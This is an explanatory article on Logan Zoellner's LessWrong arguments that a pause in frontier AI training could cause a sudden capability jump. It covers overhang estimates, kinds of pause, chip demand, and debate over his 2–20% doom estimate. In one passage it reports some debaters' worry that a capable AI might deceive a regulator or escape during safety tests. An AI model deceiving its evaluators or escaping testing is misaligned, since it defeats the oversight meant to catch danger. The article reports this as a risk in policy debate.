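# Logan Zoellner's arguments on LessWrong against pausing AI development

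## Zoellner's writings and the proposals to pause AI

Logan Zoellner is a mathematician and machine-learning practitioner who writes on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Zoellner expects AI to match human intellect within years, puts the chance that this ends in catastrophe at 2–20%, and argues that pausing the training of the largest AI models could add to the danger. A pause here means a halt, by agreement or law, to some part of AI development. Zoellner does not share the view of some opponents of a pause that AI is hype and needs no restraint, and nothing in the texts below amounts to accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible.

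Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI may kill everyone, founded LessWrong in 2009. Its members use several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. "Doom" means AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity, and a person's P(doom) is the probability they assign to it.

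Zoellner has written little about their own work. In a 2022 post, Zoellner offers opinions as a data point from someone trained in formal mathematics and cryptography who has applied machine learning to real-world problems for more than ten years, and advises readers not to trust those opinions too much. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, Zoellner mentions writing code with Copilot, an AI programming assistant.

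### The main texts

Some of these texts carry no date in archived copies, and the dates below then rest on what the writers mention.

- By 5 May 2022: "Various Alignment Strategies (and how likely they are to work)", a LessWrong post in which Zoellner goes through a dozen approaches to alignment and gives a verdict on each. Ten months or more before anyone signed the letter that made pausing a public issue, Zoellner already doubted in this post that the world could freeze AI below human level, because a single defector could quickly gain enormous power.
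- Spring 2022, apparently: *The Last Paperclip*, a short story that grew out of the comments on that post. A "paperclip maximizer" is the forum's stock example of an AI that pursues a worthless goal with superhuman skill. Zoellner wrote the story to make the best case for a claim about such machines, that they would count as aligned if all one wanted from the future was that it be interesting. A note at the top makes clear that Zoellner does not recommend building one.
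- 2022 to 2024 or later: technical comments, which the Alignment Forum gathers under the heading *All of Logan Zoellner's Comments + Replies*. They deal with how close language models are to AGI and what the models still lack.
- Between August 2023 and January 2025: comments under another member's essay, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. Here Zoellner estimates that the largest training run after a three-year pause could be some 32,000 times the size of the largest before it. The essay's author drafted it in August 2023 and published it later, and Zoellner's example treats Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which came out in January 2025, as still to come.
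- 2023 or later: *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, the post with the 2–20% estimate. Zoellner starts from a low prior, the probability one gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion, and allows the case for doom one bit of evidence, which is enough to double the odds. (One bit takes a claim from one chance in five, odds of 1 to 4, to one in three, odds of 1 to 2.)

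Archived copies of LessWrong threads often omit commenters' names, but the 32,000-fold estimate can be attributed to Zoellner because another participant, agreeing that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, adds "as Logan argues".

Zoellner responds to a proposal to pause only in that thread, and none of the texts makes a complete case against one. Together, they suggest the following position. A pause that governments might accept would stop the largest training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving and budgets kept growing, so the first models trained afterwards would be far more capable than any studied before. The existing arguments for doom are too weak to justify a much higher estimate of the danger, and several approaches to alignment have a good chance of working as long as AI improves gradually. Joining these claims into one argument is an inference,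 but a reasonable one, because the sudden jump described in the first claim would prevent the gradual improvement that the last one depends on.

### How close Zoellner thinks AGI is

A reader of *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* asked what period the 2–20% covered. The reply, evidently from Zoellner, gave a "90/10 timeframe" for AGI of 3 to 15 years. This presumably means a 10% chance that AGI arrives in less than 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 15.

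Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and nearly all of them use a type of neural network called the transformer. Zoellner explained some of the reasoning in comments on the Alignment Forum, arguing that a transformer by itself will never be AGI. A person given the rules of Sudoku will make some random attempts, notice what works, back out of mistakes and eventually arrive at a method. Zoellner thought a pure next-token predictor cannot do this with a puzzle absent from its training data. As evidence, Zoellner cited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which could not play tic-tac-toe. Users of Manifold, a prediction-market site, had also spent a year trying without success to get it to carry out a Sudoku-solving procedure.

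Despite these limitations, Zoellner was fairly optimistic about AGI, suggesting that a very small program wrapped around the transformer might supply the backtracking, much as in AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for geometry problems. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied that he had never meant bare transformers, only transformers with the additions that developers already wrap around them. Zoellner thought that, for such a system, the transformer was "probably about 90% there" and that what remained was trial and error, some kind of long-term memory and a handful of default heuristics. Larger models would help, in Zoellner's view, but scale alone would never be enough. The GPT-4 examples are now old. The claim that the missing parts lie outside the transformer matters more for a pause, because it bears on what a limit on model size would stop.

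Zoellner also doubted that AI would run short of training data. He argued that humans learn from far less text than Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, and that developers had barely begun to use video. Systems could also generate unlimited data by playing against themselves, as game-playing programs do. Donald Hobson, another commenter, accepted that there was plenty of data but did not think the next neural networks would make advances in fundamental physics, design a fusion reactor or achieve breakthroughs in AI research. Zoellner asked why not, since a computer can simulate all of these. Hobson answered that a network in training looks for flaws in the simulation, whereas a human engineer looks for designs that will work outside it. Neither thought the technology was trivial, but they disagreed about how general the next systems would be.

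### The open letter of March 2023 and the debate after it

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The pause would apply only to these training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and people measure its size by the computing power it uses. Laboratories could continue research on existing systems and inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading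 laboratory stopped training as it asked.

That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement for doing good as effectively as possible, arranged a debate on the movement's forum. Zoellner was not one of the eleven people on the programme. None of the debaters defended a plain six-month pause, though several had signed the letter. The companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, and when the pause ended everyone would be in the same position as before, except that chips would have improved.

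The debaters proposed various alternatives. One was to pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and only for as long as the lead over less careful rivals allowed. David Manheim wanted a regulator that would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models (the most capable at a given time) for signs of danger. Some wanted a total stop because they thought a sufficiently capable AI might deceive the regulator or escape during the tests.

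The best-known argument against a pause is Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause could raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Work on more capable systems would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules. And a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and it is called slow if it takes years and fast if it takes days or months. Belrose worried that one AI or a handful of them would improve so abruptly that they gained immense power.

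The worry about speed rests on the idea of an overhang, which is unused potential in chips, algorithms or money that builds up during a pause and that developers could use all at once when it ends. The idea was in circulation well before Zoellner's comments. The August 2023 draft of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* complained that people who invoked overhangs rarely made clear what they were arguing. It distinguished the claim that a pause does net harm from the weaker claim that it does less good than one might think, and both from the claim that campaigning for a pause is a waste of effort or bad publicity. Zoellner contributed a set of numbers to the thread to support the strongest claim, or something close to it, arguing that a pause that ends in a large, sudden change is dangerous in itself.

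### Three kinds of pause

Those debating a pause in 2023 disagreed about whether it could work at all, whether it would do good or harm, and, if it was a good idea, when it should start and end. The overhang argument depends heavily on which activities stop, and the participants in the LessWrong thread had at least three different proposals in mind.

The mildest proposal is a cap on the largest training runs. A government would limit the computing power a developer may use to train one model, perhaps to the level of GPT-4, and enforce the limit by tracking high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries that will not take part. Training below the limit would continue as before. Some supporters would raise the limit slightly every year, since chips get cheaper and a fixed limit becomes easier to evade. Critics answer that developers would look for loopholes, for example by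 building models that nominally fall below the limit but use their computing power more efficiently.

Zoellner assumed that any real pause would be a cap on training large models. Zoellner thought a halt to all research on current language models was unlikely, and that much of the progress in running them faster came from hobbyists trying to get models to work on their own machines, whom a cap would not affect. Another commenter agreed that a cap was the only realistic form of pause, and thought it left "90% of the problem with overhang". A cap would also leave developers free to work on memory and trial and error, which Zoellner thought transformers lacked, because neither needs a training run of record size. Zoellner does not draw this conclusion, but the two sets of comments together imply it. One participant in the thread expected a cap to push effort towards building existing models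 into more capable systems, and saw this as a reason to pause, because such systems seemed easier to align.

A halt to all AI research would be a much larger undertaking, covering work on algorithms as well as the big training runs. One commenter's list of what would have to stop included hardware, basic science on learning and even studies of the brain. The overhang argument is much weaker under such a halt. The commenter who put the problem at 90% under a cap conceded that if research really stopped, only hardware would improve much and the essay's reasoning would hold, but thought such a halt "pretty unrealistic".

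The dispute goes beyond this difference in definitions. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* also discusses a pause in large training runs. It argues that stopping those runs would reduce demand for everything that feeds into them, so companies would spend less on chips and research and fewer people would enter the field. Zoellner thought that demand from other uses would sustain the spending. The two sides could therefore agree on the wording of a cap and still disagree about how large an overhang it would leave.

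The third proposal is to limit chip production. In the 2023 debate, chip controls were mainly a way to enforce a cap on training runs. A participant in the LessWrong thread, apparently one whom another commenter calls Russel Thor, wanted to delay the chip factories themselves. Thor argued that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time the way programmers can catch up on software. Unusually, Thor thought it more than 90% likely that the current approach to language models was reaching a plateau, and expected the real danger to come from a much better design or much better hardware. On that view, a cap on training runs restrains the current approach, which is the least dangerous of the three.

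A limit on chip production could appeal to anyone worried about an overhang, even someone who does not share Thor's forecast, because it would directly slow the build-up of chips. A cap leaves the factories running, and so might a halt to research, depending on whether it extends to hardware. None of the comments identifiable as Zoellner's discusses limiting production, and Zoellner's estimate of the jump starts from three years of uninterrupted progress in hardware.

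## The argument that a pause would cause a sudden jump

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance only if two claims hold. The first is that alignment researchers make most of their progress by studying models close to superhuman. The second is that capability rebounds so fast when the pause ends that researchers lose more time with powerful models than the pause gained them. The essay sets the first claim aside and argues that the second is far from obvious.

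Zoellner illustrated the worry with a ten-point scale. Without a pause, AI gains one point of capability per period for ten periods. With a pause, it stays at zero for nine periods and gains all ten points in the last. Both paths end at ten, but with the pause nobody gets to work with a model at level five or eight. Zoellner did not think this reasoning was crazy, but thought it assumed a lot. It requires danger to begin at ten points rather than at seven or two, and AI to gain all ten points in the final period.

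The author doubted that a pause would cause a sudden jump, because lower demand during the pause would hold back hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and each could delay progress afterwards. Infrastructure includes software for managing very large training runs and a concentration of talented people working on one problem. Many of the steps also have to happen in order, so working through an overhang might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have taken without one. The author would be much less surprised by a spike if a pause held back only one input while the rest advanced rapidly.

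The argument also depends on how fast developers would catch up after a pause. People who worry about losing time with powerful models often expect the final approach to superintelligence to last a couple of years at most. A pause would take away much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year, and the author thought that unlikely.

### Zoellner's arithmetic

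The author saw the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a jump. Zoellner thought a shortage pointed the other way, presumably because manufacturers could use the pause to catch up with their orders, and multiplied three kinds of growth over a three-year pause:

- Chips, 64 times. By Zoellner's figure, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was 4 times better at inference than the 3090 before it. Three more generations at that rate give 4 × 4 × 4.
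- Algorithms, another 64 times. Zoellner believed that algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, and so allowed them at least as much. A training run costing the same as before would then be 4,096 times larger in effect, meaning that it would achieve what once took 4,096 times the computing.
- Spending, 8 times. The largest runs had been growing about 3 times a year. Zoellner assumed a more cautious doubling, since the economic value of language models would become more obvious the longer the pause lasted.

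The product is 32,768, a step that Zoellner considered risky whether or not alignment research depends on advanced models.

At Zoellner's rates, growth is 32-fold a year (4 × 4 × 2), so three years without a pause would also lead to a 32,768-fold increase. Along the way, however, researchers could study models 32 times and then 1,024 times larger than today's. A pause would remove those intermediate models, so the dispute is about the size of the jump rather than the end point.

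A figure like 32,768 also makes the jump sound bigger than it would be, because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power. Zoellner reckoned that a 64-fold increase in computing power was more than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since 32,768 is 64 to the power of 2.5, the jump would equal roughly two and a half of those differences at once.

### Testing the three factors

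The chip factor is the weakest. Nvidia released the 3090, 4090 and 5090 in 2020, 2022 and 2025, or about one generation every two years. A three-year pause would span one and a half generations. At a fourfold gain per generation, the chip factor would be 8 instead of 64, which reduces the total to 4,096. Nvidia now releases data-centre chips more often, and Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, an analyst's note, describes supply plans on an annual cadence. But a yearly release doesn't necessarily bring a fourfold gain, and Zoellner compared cards rather than computing power per dollar. One long-range projection discussed on LessWrong has computing power per dollar growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year after inflation, or 2.7 over three years.

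Zoellner's factor of 64 for algorithms implies a gain of 4 times a year over three years. At 3 times a year, the factor would be 27. Zoellner's main example, the work of hobbyists, concerns inference, and only some of those savings carry over to training. Still, there is good evidence that most algorithmic research would continue under a cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each one. Barnett concluded that caps on computing power would be unlikely to slow such work much by themselves, although the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year.

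EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary summary, attributes 91% of efficiency gains at frontier scale to innovations that help small models very little. Developers working under a cap might never notice such an innovation, but any they did find would improve efficiency all at once when large runs resumed.

If a pause also reduced the computing available for research, algorithms would improve more slowly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving the computing while keeping the researchers would cut the rate to about 73% of its previous level, and Zoellner's factor of 64 would become 21.

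Doubling spending each year fits current behaviour. NVIDIA reported that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was up 110% from a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the computing used for training grows 5 times a year through better chips and bigger budgets combined. Over three years that is a 125-fold increase, compared with Zoellner's 512-fold (64 × 8). Budgets also depend on investors' confidence. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) blame a $3 trillion fall in the stock market in November 2026 partly on doubts about AI revenue. They cite the advisory firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. A long pause could deepen such doubts, and all of these growth rates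 come from periods without a pause.

| Assumptions over three years | Chips | Algorithms | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoellner's figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | about 32,800 |
| Training compute up 5 times a year (Epoch AI) | 125, with spending | 64 | counted under chips | 8,000 |
| One chip generation every two years | 8 | 64 | 8 | about 4,100 |
| Chips up 1.4 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 2.7 | 27 | 8 | about 590 |
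| Chips up 1.4 times a year, research computing halved, budgets flat | 2.7 | 21 | 1 | about 58 |

The last row roughly matches what the essay's author expected. Its 58-fold step equals a little more than one year of ordinary growth at Zoellner's rates, so AI would end up almost two years behind where it would have been without the pause. The rows above it show larger steps and shorter delays. The size of the step therefore depends less on exactly how fast chips improve than on whether the pause would dampen spending and research, which Zoellner and the author went on to argue about.

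### Whether chip makers need frontier training

The author replied that the shortage had arisen with no pause in force, which suggested that chip makers were cautious even in a boom. They might become even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted fewer chips. The author asked whether Zoellner really believed that Nvidia ignored demand when planning, and whether laboratories would keep raising their budgets smoothly if the pause lasted ten years.

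Zoellner offered other explanations for the shortage. There are physical limits on how fast anyone can build things, and Nvidia had a monopoly on AI chips that customers could buy. Monopolists produce less in order to charge more, but Zoellner expected competitors to end Nvidia's monopoly eventually and increase supply. Zoellner also called it "completely implausible" that a handful of laboratories accounted for all demand. Nvidia was a video-game company that had developed its hardware without help from AI laboratories, and people would want more and more inference from existing models even if training stopped.

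The point about video games is weaker now. Of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the October 2026 quarter, $107.6 billion came from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists the remaining $8.2 billion, or 7%, under "Edge Computing". Gaming brought in $4.3 billion of Nvidia's $57 billion in revenue a year earlier, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. Nvidia came to make these chips because of games, but gaming revenue could not pay for its present rate of development if AI customers left.

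The argument from inference is much stronger than it was in 2023. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even though that capacity is also growing quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A cap on training would therefore free chips for a market that is short of them.

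How much of the demand would survive depends on what laboratories use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a laboratory that uses 64% of its computing for research to improve capabilities and 19% for serving customers. The figures are illustrative, but if real laboratories divide their computing similarly, Zoellner was right that the race to build better models accounts for much of the demand. However, much of that research consists of experiments far smaller than the largest training run, and a cap would not affect them.

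Inference also affects how quickly developers could use an overhang. Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year of lead time to order chips and build data centres. A developer that had to expand 64-fold after a pause would face almost two extra years, the kind of delay the essay's author had in mind. A developer that had spent the pause equipping data centres to serve customers could switch some of them to training much sooner.

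Other participants in the thread mostly thought demand would hold up. One, probably Russel Thor, who wanted to delay chip factories, called it extreme to suppose that a pause would keep people out of the field. Thor thought that would require a pause of five years or more, with the whole world expecting it to continue. Existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years, and robotics would need chips even without better AI. The commenter who thought a cap left 90% of the problem agreed that supply chains and expertise limit hardware more than demand does. This commenter added that a cap might even attract investment, because new companies could catch up with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic while the cap held them back, and then race them when it ended.

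Thor's factory proposal would reduce the spending factor as well as the chip factor, since a larger budget cannot buy chips that nobody has made. It would do little about improvements in algorithms, which by Zoellner's figures would still leave a 64-fold step on their own. Thor also suggested making any limit on training more than 100 times stricter for systems that work very differently from current ones. This assumes that laboratories were neglecting much better lines of research which a pause might push them into, and the essay's author was sceptical of that.

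A LessWrong member later called the overhang argument close to indefensible, because AI progress itself had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". On this view, chips are plentiful because companies have been racing to build better models, so a pause would have prevented much of the build-up it is supposed to leave behind. The essay's author agreed and pointed to nuclear power plants that companies were trying to build or restart for nearby data centres. This is a serious objection to assuming that a boom's chip growth would continue through a pause. But it would have been strongest before the boom, because a pause that began now would start with the factories already built and customers waiting for inference.

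Another member thought overhang could still matter if governments paused only after mass job losses. By then AI might be close to automating AI research, and a small improvement in algorithms could defeat a cap on computing power. The reply was that this requires several unlikely conditions at once, including a pause long enough for chips to accumulate but too short for useful safety research.

### Pauses in other technologies

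AI developers have never gone through a long pause, so some people have looked for precedents in other technologies. In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader proposed the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War, which nearly ended battleship construction. After the treaty regime lapsed in 1936, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. This looks like catch-up, though mostly in a different kind of ship, as if a pause in AI were followed by a surge in production of a new type of chip. But the country was also arming for a world war, so it would have built many ships whether or not there had been a treaty.

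A comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a reason to be careful with precedents from other technologies. Many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates while that research stops. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. If so, even a long list of technologies that never caught up after a pause would not rule out AI catching up.

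AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* names two conditions for a jump. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to return largely to where it would have been without the restriction. Zoellner and the essay's author argued almost entirely about the second condition. A government could prevent the first by raising a cap in small steps, as long as it kept control of the timing.

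### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a small real example of a pause. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

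The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. By that estimate, about 94% of the six weeks would be made up.

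That supports part of Zoellner's case, since work elsewhere can make up most of the delay when a pause stops only the large runs. But the model does not show a jump, because a median arrival date does not describe the path to it. Researchers could recover the time gradually through better algorithms and further training of existing models. The forecasters also assumed that other research would continue, which the essay's author disputes for a long pause. A six-week pause at one company is too short to change a chip maker's plans, so the case cannot test the argument about demand, and nobody can extrapolate from it to a three-year pause across the industry. One commenter also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have moved its computing to later stages of training anyway.

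Limits on research have much larger effects in the same group's estimates. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's takeoff model and found that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

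Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI. The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that it would create a significant overhang unless developers also limited algorithmic progress. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly and end close to the original trend. The forecasters argue that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and that progress might never jump suddenly if the limits stayed in place or were lifted gradually.

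## Zoellner's estimate of the danger and who must prove what

How much harm a sudden jump could do depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Zoellner addresses this in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, calling 2–20% a very low estimate by LessWrong's standards. Zoellner starts from what experts and forecasters already believe and says the arguments for doom give little reason to move far from it, but makes no positive case that AI will be safe.

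### The calculation behind the post

Zoellner started with a prediction market on Manifold, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", which stood at 13%. Traders in such a market bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as their collective estimate of the probability. Zoellner then sorted the arguments for doom into two groups.

Zoellner defines bad arguments as long lists of claims, most of them without evidence and some obviously wrong, and ignores them completely. The main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. Zoellner complained that nobody had organized the list into a single logical argument, and that it relied on assumptions that conflicted with reality, such as a fast takeoff and analogies with human evolution.

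In the weak arguments, AGI could doom everyone because it will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Zoellner considered most of these arguments rewordings of one another, so he counted them together as one bit of evidence. Counting five of them as independent, at one bit each, would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a probability of 13% to 83%.

Zoellner mistakenly writes that one bit of evidence raises a probability from 13% to 30%. One bit doubles the odds, so a probability of 13%, or odds of 13 to 87, rises to odds of 26 to 87, or 23%. Getting from 13% to 30% takes about a bit and a half. Zoellner may have read the doubled odds as a probability, since 26 divided by 87 is 0.30.

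Both 23% and 30% are above Zoellner's own range of 2% to 20%. They don't quite contradict it, because Zoellner offered the calculation as an extreme case in which nobody betting on Manifold had ever heard that AGI might be bad. People who trade on whether AI will wipe out humanity have surely heard it, so the price already reflects at least some of that bit, and adding all of it counts that part twice. With nothing added, the estimate stays at 13%, inside the range. But the post never derives the range. Someone who added a full bit would have to start between about 1% and 11% to end up within it.

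The market and the 2–20% also refer to different events. One reply, presumably Zoellner's because it defends the post in its own terms, defines doom as a universe populated by AI with no moral worth, such as paperclip maximizers. Zoellner cared little about preserving humanity in its present form, but did care about staying alive, the survival of friends and family, and a distant future whose inhabitants descend in some sense from humanity and share values such as love and curiosity. By this definition, some futures without human beings would not count as doom. Another commenter gave 20–40% for extinction and a much higher figure for humanity losing most of the resources of the cosmos, and thought "doom" too ambiguous to use in predictions.

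### The test for a strong argument

After early replies, Zoellner added an explanation of what would be persuasive. A strong argument, in Zoellner's view, fits into a sentence or two, and each of its claims is self-evident or supported by evidence. Zoellner considers it self-evident that AGI will consist of atoms, but not that it will share no human values.

Zoellner illustrated the test with nuclear power. Experts agree that it costs more than solar power, but Zoellner thinks they are wrong. Zoellner argues that regulators require nuclear plants, but not other power sources, to be as safe as possible, which guarantees that nuclear power can never be cheaper. A reader who disagrees can still check the argument, for example by looking up how much of the cost comes from regulation and whether any country builds plants for less.

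The example shows that a short argument can be easy to check, but the argument may still be wrong. One commenter who knew it well still thought solar power had the lower theoretical minimum price for a given level of safety and reliability. This commenter also pointed out that most arguments for almost anything are bad or weak, whether or not the conclusion is true. Finding many poor arguments for doom is therefore weak evidence against doom, and one good argument would outweigh them.

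Another participant tried to pass the test, starting from the premise that people will probably build superintelligence within decades. The participant argued that its values will not be friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give current systems any particular set of values and most of the people building them do not see this as a serious problem. The participant called this self-evident, noted that Zoellner and many others disagreed, and asked what should happen next. One reply was that a claim many people dispute cannot be self-evident. But under that rule, nobody can call a claim self-evident if it goes against a consensus, and the test becomes a demand for evidence.

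Zoellner dislikes long arguments because each added claim makes it less likely that all the claims are true. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 75% chance, the chance that all ten hold is under 6%. Zoellner used this calculation against a commenter who had written several paragraphs about how AI could weaken the pressures that make states look after people.

But the number of sentences in an argument is a poor guide to how many claims must be true for its conclusion to hold. Some sentences only explain a term or prevent a misunderstanding, and some offer alternatives, any one of which would be enough. The commenter replied that parts of the argument were such alternatives. If ten independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65%, so adding dangers to the list would make the conclusion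 more likely.

One participant made such an argument, claiming that dozens of independent dangers at 10% each add up to more than 99%, which is true if there are at least 44. Zoellner replied that there are also dozens of ways in which AI could prevent a mass extinction. This is a fair reply to a bare list of dangers, because they are unlikely to be independent and nobody had justified the 10%. It's a much weaker reply to someone who explains how a particular danger arises, since an unrelated benefit would not remove that danger.

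A reader who sided with neither camp thought Zoellner was right, but not quite for the right reasons. This reader argued that the case for doom depends on several doubtful claims, including that there is a coherent set of human values and that AI systems will be agents pursuing values of their own. The problem is the number of such claims and how likely each one is, not how many pages they fill. This is a better version of Zoellner's objection, but applying it requires examining the claims in *A List of Lethalities* rather than ignoring them.

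### Whether a market price is a consensus

Zoellner asked readers not to dispute the starting point, but many did anyway. They objected that the people betting on Manifold were not necessarily experts, and that an average of widely scattered opinions is not a consensus. The market also has a built-in bias, because a trader who bets on extinction and wins will not be alive to collect. The LessWrong member scrooge mcduck makes the same point about such markets generally and thinks they trade more like opinion polls. Even a bet on survival ties up the stake until 2100, so traders have little reason to correct a wrong price.

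Zoellner answered that Manifold uses play money, so most people probably answer in good faith, and that its estimate is about the same as those from surveys of experts. Zoellner also cited a study from Metaculus, another forecasting site, which found that around ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of a large group. Zoellner argued that none of the methods could be wildly wrong, because several markets and surveys all came out at 5–10%. A commenter replied that the agreement shows only that the answers are correlated, which seems right. Averaging works when people's errors are independent, and forecasters who read the same arguments about an unprecedented event may well share their errors.

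The current figures don't agree especially well either. James Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed the original market at 14%, with 814 traders, in June 2026, so it has hardly changed. On Metaculus, lbiii's question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered one version of the question, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon.

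The table applies Zoellner's one bit to each of these starting points.

| Starting point | Before | After one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, fewer than 5,000 people left | 2% | 4% |
| Survey of researchers, median | 5% | 10% |
| Manifold, when Zoellner wrote | 13% | 23% |
| Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 25% |
| Survey of researchers, mean | 16.2% | 28% |

Much of Zoellner's 2–20% range can therefore come from choosing a different consensus. Definitions do not fully explain the spread, because the survey's median is much lower than Manifold's figure even though its question also covers disempowerment, which should make it higher. The choice of whom to ask matters even more. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience answered nearly the same question before the discussion began, and their mean was 50.5%. Neither people who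 attend an event about extinction nor people who bet on it are a random sample.

This doesn't make 2–20% unreasonable, but the consensus is too loose to serve as a neutral baseline that everyone else must justify departing from. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

### Who has to give reasons

The commenter who raised the most thoughtful objection in the thread agreed with Zoellner that the arguments for doom were incomplete, but said the arguments for survival were equally incomplete. The commenter compared the debate to asking, before the internal combustion engine existed, whether people could survive driving a speedboat at 90 miles an hour. They often do, depending on the engineering and the pilot. The commenter therefore thought that progress would require detailed scenarios about what kind of AGI people build,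 who controls it and how they keep it safe. Without them, the commenter started from about a 50% chance of survival, because no species has ever made something smarter than itself.

Zoellner replied that anyone whose base rate differs greatly from the experts' should be able to explain why. Zoellner considered it another bad argument to say that one has thought about it a lot but can't give the details. A different reader asked Zoellner for a good argument that humanity would survive, and thought that if neither side had a good argument, the logical estimate was 50%.

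But the 50% does not follow. Not knowing what will happen justifies 50% only if there are two possible outcomes and no reason to think either more likely. Someone who divided the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment, muddling through and flourishing could just as easily give each 25%. Another participant objected that anyone who assigned 50% to every catastrophe that nobody can rule out would worry about far too many things. The estimate therefore needs some reason to treat AI differently from those other catastrophes.

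Zoellner's rule has a similar gap, because someone who starts at 50% could ask him to defend 13% in two sentences, with evidence. The thread contains no such defence beyond the appeal to markets and surveys. One commenter observed that priors are hard to put into arguments, even when hearing arguments helped form them. Deferring to a consensus makes sense when the people behind it have a record of being right about similar questions. No such record exists here, so both sides bear about the same burden of proof.

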